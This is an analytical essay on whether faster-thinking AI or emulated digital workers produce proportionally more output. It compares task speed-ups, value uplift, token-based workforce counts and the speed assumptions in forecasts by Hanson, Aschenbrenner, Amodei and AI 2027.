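# Does Faster Thinking Produce More Output? Speed-up Assumptions in Projections of Digital Workers

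## What a speed-up means and how it differs from output

A digital worker is an AI system, or an emulated mind (a person's brain copied into software), that does work a person could do at a computer. Forecasters, economists and AI companies have tried to estimate what large numbers of these workers would be worth, and many of their projections start from an assumed speed. The digital worker thinks 10, 100 or 1,000 times faster than a person and, in the simplest version of the argument, gets that many times as much done. Whether that follows depends on what "faster" refers to and on all the other steps needed to turn a thought into a finished product that somebody wants.

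*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from the AI company OpenAI, collected 220 office tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. The professionals reported that a task took 404 minutes on average, which is most of a working day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, produced a draft about 90 times faster, or in about four and a half minutes. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported the gap as roughly a hundredfold.

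GPT-5 drafts a report in 4.5 minutes, about 90 times faster than the 404 minutes a human expert needs, but a firm that bought it would not get 90 times as many reports. An expert has to read each draft, which took 109 minutes. Graders preferred the draft to a human expert's version only 39% of the time, and Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the expert writes the report in the other 61% of cases. The average job then takes 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) minutes, or about 360, which is 1.12 times faster than working without AI. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the figure rises to 1.39. A faster model would hardly help. With a single attempt per job, GPT-5 would reach only 1.14 even if it drafted instantly. An older model, GPT-4o, wrote its drafts 327 times faster than the experts but would have slowed them down overall, because graders preferred only one in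 eight of its drafts.

The calculation probably underestimates the speed-up. It assumes the expert completely rewrites every losing draft, although graders most often described GPT-5's losing drafts as acceptable but weaker, and it ignores the time needed to check human reports. Models have also improved a lot since 2025. But even a model that won every comparison would make the expert only about 3.6 times faster, as long as reading a draft takes 109 minutes.

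### Four quantities with one name

People use "speed-up" to mean at least four things. One is thinking speed, which is how many times faster a single digital worker gets through a chain of thought than a person gets through the same one. GPT-5's figure of 90 is roughly a measure of this.

Speed is separate from the number of copies, meaning how many digital workers run at the same time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave both in a forecast that *Counting AGIs* quotes: "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, and soon after at 10x+ human speed". Multiplying the two can mislead, because they can't always substitute for each other. Suppose a proof takes one mathematician a year of unbroken thought, with each step depending on the one before. A hundred million workers at human speed would still need a year to finish it, while one worker at ten times that speed would need about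 five weeks.

Estimates of the AI workforce often combine the number of AI copies and their speed in a single figure. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* divides the tokens (word fragments) that a company's models process in a day by the number a person processes while reading, thinking and writing. A thousand copies at human speed therefore count as the same number of workers as a hundred copies at ten times human speed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading AI company could run a workforce equivalent to at least millions of top researchers, once models reach expert level at today's running costs. This figure could reflect any mix of number and speed. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* comes closer to counting copies alone, estimating that 33 to 171 million leading-model agents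 could run at once on memory chips shipped through 2027.

Task speed-up is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. It depends heavily on when timing stops. For the same GPT-5 draft, the speed-up is 90 if timing stops when the draft appears and 1.12 if it stops when the expert has a report fit to send.

Value uplift is how many times more valuable someone's total work becomes when they have AI and can change which tasks they do. Between February and April 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked 349 technical workers about speed and value separately (METR, 2026). The median answer was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how METR worded the value question. These are self-reports, and METR doubts the size of the reported gains, but respondents evidently did not think that finishing tasks three times faster had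 made their work three times as valuable.

### What the productivity statistics measure

Throughput is the number of tasks someone finishes per day or per month, regardless of their value. A consultancy that produces ten times as many reports has ten times the throughput, even if its clients read none of them. Official productivity figures use a stricter measure. The handbook page of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* defines labour productivity as real output (the quantity of goods and services produced) divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity compares output with all measured inputs combined, including labour and capital and, in figures for single industries, energy, materials and bought-in services.

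The difference between labour productivity and total factor productivity matters more than usual for digital workers, because their hours are recorded as chips, data centres or a computing bill rather than as hours worked. Imagine a firm that halves its staff hours, spends exactly the wages it saved on rented computing, and produces as much as before. Its labour productivity has doubled, but its total factor productivity has barely changed, because it has replaced labour with a similar amount of computing. In the Bureau's accounting, growth in labour productivity is approximately the sum of growth in total factor productivity and the contributions from more capital per hour and a more skilled or experienced workforce. A country could therefore report a large rise in output per hour that came mostly from buying chips.

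### One engineer, three answers

In a May 2026 note, METR described a complication in relating faster tasks to more valuable work. AI speeds up some tasks more than others, and people respond by changing which tasks they do. The measured speed-up therefore depends on whether it is calculated for the tasks people did before AI or the tasks they do with it.

Uplift on old tasks is the time the old list takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new list. Uplift in value is the worth of the new day's work divided by the worth of the old day's.

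In METR's example, a software engineer works an eight-hour day and writes four documents and four code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change but leaves the time for a document unchanged. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of task, and so now produces four documents and eight code changes a day.

The old list took 8 hours without AI and takes 6 with it, an uplift of 33%. The new list takes 8 hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, an uplift of 50%. METR assumes that value equals the square root of (documents × code changes), so an extra code change is worth more to an engineer who has many documents. Value rises from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.66, an uplift of about 41%.

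Value rises by between 33% and 50%, for a reason that has little to do with the formula and depends on what else the engineer could have done. With AI, the old list takes 6 hours, so in an 8-hour day the engineer could have kept the old mix and done a third more of everything, for a third more value. They chose a different mix, which must be worth at least as much, so value rises by at least 33%. Without AI, the new list would have taken 12 hours, so the engineer could have done two-thirds of it in an 8-hour day. They chose the old list instead, which must have been worth at least as much as that two-thirds. The new list is therefore worth at most one and a half times the old one, so value rises by at most 50%.

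Economists have known this argument for about a century from the study of price indices, where the old and new baskets of goods bracket the true change in the cost of living. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove the ordering in *Formal Uplift*, the mathematical companion to METR's note, on the condition that value scales proportionally, so that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. The ordering also requires that the engineer knows how much AI helps with each task and tries to get the most value out of the day. In practice, people misjudge how much AI helps and spend time on tools they are still learning, and METR concedes that such things could reverse the order.

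The gap between the three figures depends on how much the relative time required for different tasks has changed. In METR's more extreme case, a code change that took five hours before AI now takes one.

| | Code changes twice as fast | Code changes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Day without AI | 4 documents, 4 code changes | 4 documents, 0.8 code changes |
| Day with AI | 4 documents, 8 code changes | 4 documents, 4 code changes |
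| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Uplift in value | about 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

All three figures in the right-hand column correctly describe the same engineer, and none is near the 400% that "five times as fast" suggests. The value figure also depends on METR's formula. In the milder case, if every code change needed its own document, the engineer would write five and a third of each and gain exactly 33%, because no other mix would be better. If code changes could fully replace documents, the engineer would write sixteen code changes and no documents, doubling the value of the day. Timing the tasks can't show which of these is closest to the truth.

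### Cadillac tasks

The gap between new-task uplift and value is widest for work that nobody bothered with before. METR uses "Cadillac task" for a task that a person does only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth much less to them than the time saved suggests. The name comes from Cunningham's draft *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (2026), which compares the effect of language models to selling a Cadillac at the price of a Toyota, rather than making every car cheaper. A Toyota driver who gets the Cadillac is better off, but by less than the difference between the cars' original prices.

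METR's survey report gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the other 36 hours are counted at normal speed and these four at 30 times that speed, the academic appears to work 3.9 times faster over the week, but the only output from the speed-up is a website. In Cunningham's own case, he spends five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would otherwise have taken eight hours, so an eight-hour day seems to contain sixteen hours of work.

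Cunningham and Whitfill give another personal example. One of them started building apps for his own use once Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, which felt like an enormous gain. But he had written essentially no such apps before, which they take as evidence that the apps were worth little relative to the effort they used to take.

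That inference is sound, but it only gives an upper limit on the work's value. If a project would have taken a hundred days and nobody did it, it was worth less than a hundred days of other work, but it might have been worth ninety. AI can make both valuable and trivial work feasible, and we can't tell which is which from time records alone. METR had expected its survey to show a larger gap between speed and value than it did. Cadillac tasks may be rarer than its researchers suspected, or respondents may have had trouble separating the questions about speed and value.

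### From thinking speed to national output

Faster thinking raises a country's measured output only if it gets tasks finished sooner and those tasks are worth doing. The firm must also turn the work into something it can sell, and those sales must add to what the country produces instead of displacing another producer's sales.

Time spent checking reduces the gain, as with the 109 minutes for GPT-5's drafts, and so does time spent waiting. *Queue & AI* (2026) points out that AI can lower the average time per task while leaving more tasks that take far longer than average. When work queues for the same few people, those slow tasks delay the ones behind them. An hour saved also need not become an hour of extra work. In the survey behind *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), the correlation between the time people saved and the change in how much they produced was 0.008, which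 is practically zero.

One set of data on software covers several of these stages. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With the full range of tools, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code, saved 2.8 times as many packages of changes, worked on 1.5 times as many projects and put out 1.3 times as many releases. The study was not randomised and misses software that companies write for internal use, but the increase shrinks sharply between lines of code and releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks, steps such as human review that have not become faster and so limit the gain from the steps that have. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, find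 the same obstacle in records from 718 firms, where reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision after AI agents arrived.

Releasing an app doesn't mean people will use it. The number of new apps has risen in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. Cunningham and Whitfill note that workers report feeling 2 to 10 times more productive with AI, while economy-wide GDP and total factor productivity are still growing modestly.

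## Projections that assume digital workers think faster than people

The best-known projections of a digital workforce assume that digital workers think 10 to 1,000 times faster than people, but none simply multiplies output by that number. In the most dramatic projection, the world economy doubles every month because factories can make new workers quickly. In most projections that focus on research, the research goes about 4 to 10 times faster at first, because experiments take time however fast the researchers think.

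### Growth from making more workers

The oldest of these projections has no thinking speed in it. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), took a standard growth model and allowed computers to replace human workers as well as help them. Output in the model is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital, and L is labour, meaning human workers plus any machines able to replace them. The exponents set how much each input matters. With β = 0.5, for example, doubling K alone raises output by about 41%.

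While machine workers cost more than people, nobody builds any, and output grows at a rate of

g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth rate of technology, h is the growth rate of the human population, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. Once machines are cheap enough to compete for human jobs, firms build as many as they can profitably employ. Human population growth then drops out of the formula, and labour joins computers as something whose price keeps falling:

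g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson chose what he considered conservative values: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, technology improving by 1% a year, population growing by 1.5%, and computer prices halving every two years, which makes p about 0.35. The first formula gives growth of 4.3% a year, which doubles output every 16 years, and the second gives 45%, which doubles it every 18 months. If customers still want some services from a real person, so that human labour keeps a share of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months.

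This model could represent faster thinking only as cheaper labour. If a new design made every machine worker think ten times faster at no extra cost, output would jump and then keep growing at 45% a year, because the growth rate depends on how quickly prices fall, not on how low they already are. The model also has steeply diminishing returns. The machine workforce grows at about 80% a year (the 45% growth of output plus the 35% fall in prices), so output grows only a little over half as fast as the workforce.

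Fifteen years later, Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, described the machine workers in detail. They are emulated minds, or "ems", and number many billions, perhaps trillions. A typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed. The chapter *Variations* puts the typical speed within a factor of four of that (250 to 4,000 times). The choice of speed depends heavily on the size of cities. Two ems running at 1,000 times human speed can meet in virtual reality without noticeable delay if they are within 15 kilometres of each other, but much faster ems would have to wait for signals to cross the city.

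Hanson's em economy doubles roughly every month. He attributes this faster growth to stronger competition, the greater importance of computers, and especially factories' ability to make workers as quickly as they make other equipment. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he described slow human population growth as a big limit on today's economy, which doubles about every 15 years. He lists the idea that the ems' speed explains the faster growth among the myths about growth, and writes that running faster "should not much increase growth". An em's running cost rises in proportion to its speed, so a firm pays as much for one em at 1,000 times human speed as for 1,000 ems at human speed.

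His estimate of the doubling time doesn't use thinking speed either, so it would be the same if ems thought no faster than we do. He bases it partly on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods, and partly on past growth. By Hanson's figures, the world economy doubled every 230,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 860 years under farming, and every 15 years under modern industry. Growth sped up about 267-fold and then about 57-fold. Another jump in that range would shorten the doubling time to between about three weeks and three months, though two past jumps are a weak basis for predicting a third.

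An em at 1,000 times human speed would experience each month as about 83 years. To the em, its economy would seem to grow less than a fifth as fast as ours seems to us, and according to the book's *Introduction*, ems would find their world more stable than we find ours. If output rose in proportion to thinking speed, an em would see its economy double about every 15 subjective years, as we do.

Hanson has also objected to multiplying the number of researchers by their speed. *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, quotes an argument that replacing a thousand average AI researchers with a million emulated ones, each 100 times better and a million times faster, would make research go 100 billion times faster. The multiplication is correct, but it treats every additional researcher as worth as much as the first. Hanson replies that returns diminish as researchers are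 added.

### Fast researchers and slow experiments

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) applies a similar multiplication to AI companies and then discards most of the result. In the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he assumes that by 2027 these companies will have tens of millions of AI chips for running models, each costing about a dollar an hour. A dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, so the chips could produce around a trillion tokens an hour. He guesses from the pace of an internal monologue that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. He divides the chips' hourly output by the person's to get about 170 million human-equivalents, which he rounds up to 200 million. He then reserves half the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million.

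Aschenbrenner then suggests that a company could choose to run about a million copies at 100 times human speed. He seems to count speed twice, because his 100 million, like other counts based on tokens, already includes the speed of the copies. If each copy starts at five times human speed, as he assumes, there are only 20 million of them, and his own method for trading numbers against speed would leave fewer than 200,000 at 100 times human speed. He also predicts 100 million copies at 100 times human speed soon afterwards, once the AI researchers have found ways to make models run faster. His evidence is that about a year after GPT-4's release, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash ran about ten times faster than the original GPT-4, with similar scores on reasoning tests.

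The error hardly affects Aschenbrenner's forecast for research, because he doesn't calculate it from the size or speed of the workforce. He predicts that a decade of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in how much ability a company gets from a given amount of computing, would take a year or less. That is a tenfold acceleration from what he describes as a million times more research effort. Nearly all of the effort is wasted because the AI researchers have no more chips for experiments than the human ones had. The forecast therefore depends on how much better the AI researchers could use those chips, and he finds it hard to believe that the improvement would be less than tenfold.

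Aschenbrenner offers some support for this. Some human researchers make ten times as much progress as others with the same computing, and colleagues at AI companies agreed that a project could usually cut its computing by a factor of 3 to 10 by avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments. Thinking quickly helps with both, since a fast researcher can spend the equivalent of months checking an experiment before starting it. But Aschenbrenner also reports a good objection from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning but contribute little to progress at the leading companies, and Bradbury thinks this is because they lack chips. Aschenbrenner replies that most of them worked on other kinds of AI and don't know what the companies know. That may explain their small contribution, but it isn't a reason to expect a tenfold acceleration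 rather than a threefold one.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reaches a similar number for biology. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI model that take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. He bases the number of copies on how many the computing used to train the model could run once training ends. He expects them to make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal rate.

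Amodei starts from what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence, which are low when something else is in short supply. More thought does little for a laboratory waiting for cells to grow, just as more pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. Experiments on cells can take days or weeks, those on animals months, and those on people often years. He still expects a large gain because he thinks that a handful of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of progress in biology, and that many of them could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. The same few people tend to make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than the number of experiments.

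He considers a hundredfold acceleration and mostly rejects it. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. If the 1,000 years of progress took ten years, the average rate would be the same in both cases, so his doubt must be about the delay before the first results. Each round of experiments takes a certain amount of time, and some discoveries need several rounds in sequence. A large workforce can pursue many discoveries at once, but it can't finish any of them before the necessary rounds are over. On this account, extra copies are more useful than extra speed once thinking is no longer the main source of delay.

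A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay at about a million workers, slightly smarter than the smartest people and perhaps 100 times faster, for up to a decade. The commenter expects AI to become far more capable and numerous in that time, and to expand energy production and computing so much that many problems no computer can solve today become solvable. Amodei also expects AI to keep improving itself, but he thinks this will matter less than it seems because factors other than intelligence will still limit scientific progress. They disagree, then, about how far a more capable workforce could get around slow experiments, for instance by replacing them with simulations. Amodei allows for some of this, and expects AI to find more ways around such limits over time.

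In April 2025, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario about AI research, where experiments run on computers and usually finish sooner than those in biology. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define a "superhuman coder" partly by its speed. Using 5% of its computing power, an AI company must be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, and each agent must finish coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time that the company's best coder needs. They add that an agent can meet the speed requirement without thinking or writing 30 times faster. They chose 30 as a threshold, so the figure is not evidence that such a system will exist.

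Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that the agents' combined speed, number and skill make coding about 100 times faster. They estimate that algorithmic progress becomes only five times faster (four in the scenario's main text), so a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI. Coding takes almost no time by then, but researchers still have to spend time waiting for experiments to run, discussing the results and deciding what to try next, and these steps take up nearly all of the remaining time.

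The improvement in the AI models themselves would be even smaller. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* attributes about half of AI scaling since 2020 to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. If computing power stayed fixed, ten times faster algorithmic progress would therefore make AI improve five times faster overall. By the same arithmetic, the superhuman coder's fivefold gain would make AI improve 2.5 times faster.

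Ability matters much more than speed in the later stages of the forecast. A "superhuman AI researcher" can choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human, and a "superintelligent AI researcher" is far better than any human. Both have the same thirtyfold speed and numbers as the superhuman coder, yet Kokotajlo and Lifland expect algorithmic progress to go 25 times faster with the superhuman researcher and 250 times faster with the superintelligent one. They estimate that people alone would need 19 years to get from the first to the second, with an 80% range of 2.3 to 380 years. In the scenario, this takes three months, from August to November 2027.

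### The exponent that each projection implies

We can compare these projections by calculating the power of the assumed speed that gives the predicted output. This implied exponent is ln(output multiplier) / ln(thinking speed). With an exponent of 1, thinking 100 times faster produces 100 times as much output. With an exponent of 0.5, it produces ten times as much, and with an exponent of 0, speed makes no difference.

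| Projection | Speed relative to people | Copies | Predicted output | What sets the output | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2001 | Not specified | As many as firms can profitably employ | Growth of 45% a year, up from 4.3% | Falling price of machine labour | None |
| Hanson, 2016 | About 1,000 | Billions, perhaps trillions | Economy doubles every month, 180 times as often as now | How fast factories can make workers | 0.75 |
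| Aschenbrenner | 100 | 100 million | Algorithmic progress 10 times faster | How well researchers use a fixed supply of chips | 0.50 |
| Amodei | 10 to 100 | Millions | Biology about 10 times faster | Time that experiments take | 1.00 to 0.50 |
| AI 2027, superhuman coder | 30, for finished coding tasks | 30 per human researcher | Algorithmic progress 4 to 5 times faster | Research steps other than coding | 0.41 to 0.47 |
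| AI 2027, superhuman AI researcher | 30, for finished research tasks | 30 per human researcher | Algorithmic progress 25 times faster | Ability to choose experiments | 0.95 |
| AI 2027, superintelligent AI researcher | 30, for finished research tasks | 30 per human researcher | Algorithmic progress 250 times faster | Ability far above the best human's | 1.62 |

These exponents are calculated as if speed caused the whole gain, including any part that has other causes, so they don't estimate what speed itself contributes. Hanson's 2016 projection has an exponent of 0.75, even though he thinks speed adds little to growth. In AI 2027, the exponent more than triples between the coder and the superintelligent researcher, while speed stays at 30.

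The exponents also leave out the number of copies. If we use the million-fold increase in research effort that Aschenbrenner describes, instead of a speed of 100, his tenfold acceleration implies an exponent of 0.17. Thirty times as many agents working 30 times faster would supply 900 times as much coding labour, and AI 2027's fivefold gain then implies an exponent of 0.24. These lower figures better reflect how sharply the forecasters expect returns to extra research labour to diminish, although they still ignore any difference in ability between AI and human researchers.

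There is also no reason for the exponent to stay the same as speed rises. Amodei gives one forecast for the whole range from 10 to 100 times human speed, which, taken literally, means that the first tenfold increase in speed makes biology ten times faster and the second adds nothing. The projections also cover different outputs. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress is not equivalent to doubling the growth rate of the world economy, and we can't infer from either how much more a company would sell.

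### How the forecasts have fared

In 2001, Hanson cited his earlier extrapolation from economic history, whose median prediction was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. World output is still growing by a few per cent a year, though Hanson had warned that the prediction was very uncertain. *The Age of Em* allows about a century for emulations to arrive, so its projected monthly doubling of the economy remains untested.

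Aschenbrenner expected AI to speed up research work at AI companies by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, by more than 3 times a year later, and by 10 times or more in 2028 or 2029. The first of these forecasts looks about right so far, if we trust insiders' guesses. Amodei's period of 5 to 10 years begins only when powerful AI arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. Even if it does, nobody could fairly judge his forecast for biology before 2031.

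The AI 2027 team has published the most detailed revisions. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved the expected date for full automation of coding about three to five years later. The earlier model had forecast a superhuman coder in 2027 to 2028, and the new one forecast 2032. Most of the change came from revising the assumption about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. New evidence about AI's abilities mattered less.

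Eight months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, compared the scenario with events and judged that AI was progressing at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. AI's effect on the speed of research lagged well behind most of their other measures, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. The overall figure therefore overstates the forecast's accuracy on the part that matters most here, the conversion of faster work into faster progress.

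The same update gave median dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo chose November 2027, Halstead January 2029 and Lifland January 2030. Lifland and colleagues changed their model to include the time a company needs to train a new system before it can benefit from better algorithms, which slowed the later stages somewhat. Halstead also allowed for steps that have to happen in sequence. In a quarter of his simulations, it takes at least six months to get from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything.

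### How many workers is 19 trillion tokens?

Aschenbrenner's projection of 100 million digital researchers depends on his guess that people think at 100 tokens a minute. Epoch AI made a similar calculation for OpenAI in 2025 and tried several ways of converting tokens into workers. The results differ so much that the choice of conversion affects the estimate more than any other input.

OpenAI's daily output of tokens can be estimated from its chips or from its usage. Epoch AI estimated that the company had the equivalent of 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for running models, enough for about 10^25 calculations a day. At 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, GPT-5 could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures suggest the lower end of that range. ChatGPT sent around 4 billion messages a day, which comes to 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens each. Adding a quarter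 as much again for software that connects directly to OpenAI's models brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median estimate of 19 trillion.

To convert tokens into workers, Epoch AI first assumed that a person thinks at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would supply roughly 80 million workers. This calculation treats a token from GPT-5 as worth the same as a token of human thought.

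Epoch AI's alternative estimate used the number of tokens GPT-5 needs to complete a task. On software tasks that METR had timed, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of work would need 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so the same 19 trillion tokens would supply only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Other forecasters compare computers with brains instead of counting tokens. If a brain performs 10^15 calculations a second, it performs nearly 10^20 in a day, and OpenAI's chips could match only about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI describes this figure as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its median estimate of 7 million workers is only about 70 times larger than 100,000.

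| What counts as a worker's day | Tokens per worker per day | Workers OpenAI could run |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking at 100 tokens a minute, as Aschenbrenner assumes | 48,000 | About 400 million |
| Thinking at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | About 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 uses for eight hours of software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Calculations in a human brain | Not used | About 100,000 |

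The top row applies Aschenbrenner's assumption to Epoch AI's total for an eight-hour day. All four rows describe the same company with the same chips, yet the largest workforce is about 4,000 times the smallest. By comparison, Epoch AI's uncertainty range for how many tokens the chips could produce spans a factor of ten.

For most purposes, tokens per task is the best of these conversions because it starts from work that GPT-5 finished, but the result still depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need by the thinking-speed measure, so a count based on translation would give many more workers than one based on software. This variation is partly why Epoch AI's median estimate of 7 million digital workers has a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median covers only tasks that AI can already do, and Epoch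 AI warns against reading it as 7 million jobs that OpenAI could fill.

The same conversion problem affects thinking speed. A model that writes 100 tokens a second is 60 times as fast as a person by Aschenbrenner's measure, but only 12 times as fast by Epoch AI's. Suppose it needs 100,000 tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. If it writes them one after another, it finishes in about 17 minutes, less than four times as fast as the person. If it needs a million tokens, it takes nearly three hours.

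## Faster workers or more of them: what speed costs and what it is worth

Counting tokens means treating speed and copies as interchangeable, which is correct only if the work splits into independent pieces. Debugging often doesn't split that way, because the result of one test determines which test to run next.

Suppose a project contains 1,000 days of work at human speed, and its longest chain of steps, each needing the result of the one before, takes 100 days. Call the total work W, the longest chain D, the number of workers N and their speed s. The project takes at least as long as the larger of these two quantities:

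W / (N × s) and D / s

Suppose a project takes 1,000 worker-days at human speed, including a 100-day chain of steps that must be done in order. With ten workers at human speed, each worker's share of the work and the chain both take 100 days, so adding more workers can't shorten the project any further. One worker at 1,000 times human speed finishes in a single day, because extra speed shortens the chain as well as the rest of the work.

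If extra speed costs no more than extra workers, as Hanson assumes for emulated minds, then faster workers are a better buy than more workers for pure thinking. The advantage shrinks when thinking alternates with slower steps. A worker who has to run an hour-long experiment after every idea waits an hour at any thinking speed. At 1,000 times human speed, that hour would feel like six weeks, so the worker would need a large supply of unrelated tasks to fill it.

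### A company with one week to do a year's work

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, is a thought experiment about how much a research company would gain from faster and more numerous staff. It compares three imaginary AI companies that can use the same total amount of computing.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
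|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | Today's mix | All about as good as today's best |
| Total computing | 10 million H100 chips for a year | The same | The same |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times faster than people, so they do 50 years of work in one. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so he expects AutomatedCorp to make algorithmic progress at least 10 times faster than NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to fall far behind NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp to gain little over it has to explain why the two steps differ.

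Speed, staff numbers and quality all change together in the experiment, so it can't isolate what speed contributes. Greenblatt and Lifland do discount extra staff heavily. They raise the fivefold increase in staff between SlowCorp and NormalCorp to the power 0.7, and the fiftyfold increase after that to the power 0.3, so each counts as roughly a threefold increase in useful labour. Even if speed produced the whole gain, a 10- to 20-fold acceleration from 50 times the speed would imply an exponent of 0.59 to 0.77. Thinking speed accounts for only part of the 50, since a factor of three comes from working around the clock and some of the rest from passing easy tasks to weaker models.

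Greenblatt and Lifland admit that the two steps may not be symmetrical. People need time to get started on a project, which hurts a company more if it has only a week than if it has a year. SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp only gains more researchers as good as the best it already had. If a few outstanding people are responsible for most of the progress, losing them matters more than adding others like them.

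A more serious objection is that companies have already balanced their spending on staff and chips, so adding much more labour alone would achieve little. Similarly, a farm with a hundredth of its usual water would grow far less wheat, but a hundred times as much water would hardly help. Greenblatt replies that labour and chips don't have to stay within a narrow balance, because the computing used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without the field getting stuck. This reply is weaker than it looks because researchers may depend mainly on experiments close in size to the leading models. Those models have grown too, so the number of such experiments has risen much less than total computing.

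SlowCorp would also inherit methods designed for a company with far more labour per chip. If companies this slow had always done AI research, they would have found methods that suited them better. Part of SlowCorp's disadvantage therefore comes from the suddenness of the change, and removing that part wouldn't make AutomatedCorp any faster.

Greenblatt's best defence is to imagine aliens who think 50 times slower than we do and have no researchers better than our median. They could raise the same objections to the value of speeding up, but he estimates that thinking at our speed would help them a great deal. This is a good reason not to assume that the benefits of speed run out at the human level. It doesn't establish whether the next fiftyfold increase is worth a factor of 20 or 3, and Greenblatt suggests that only experiments or a detailed understanding of AI research could settle that.

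### Why a language model can't simply run faster

Companies that run language models have to choose between speed and numbers too, because the same chips can serve a few users quickly or many users slowly. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out the terms of that choice. To write one token, a chip has to read all the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) from memory and do about two calculations with each. It can answer many requests in one batch, and the whole batch shares a single reading. For one chip and a short conversation, the time per token is the larger of

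p × P / B and 2 × P × b / C

where P is the number of parameters, p is the size of each in bytes, B is how many bytes the chip reads per second, b is the number of requests in the batch, and C is how many calculations the chip does per second.

Based on its advertised specifications, an H100 chip takes about 21 milliseconds to read a model's 70 billion one-byte parameters, which allows a single user 47 tokens a second. The calculations take less time than the reading until the batch reaches about 300 requests, so 300 users at once would each get the same speed, at a three-hundredth of the cost per token. Beyond 300, everyone gets slower answers and tokens stop getting cheaper.

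To run a model faster, the provider has to split it across several chips, so that each reads only part of it. The chips then have to exchange results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes longer with more chips. Past a certain number, adding chips makes the model slower. Each combination of model and chip therefore has a top speed, which customers can't raise by paying more.

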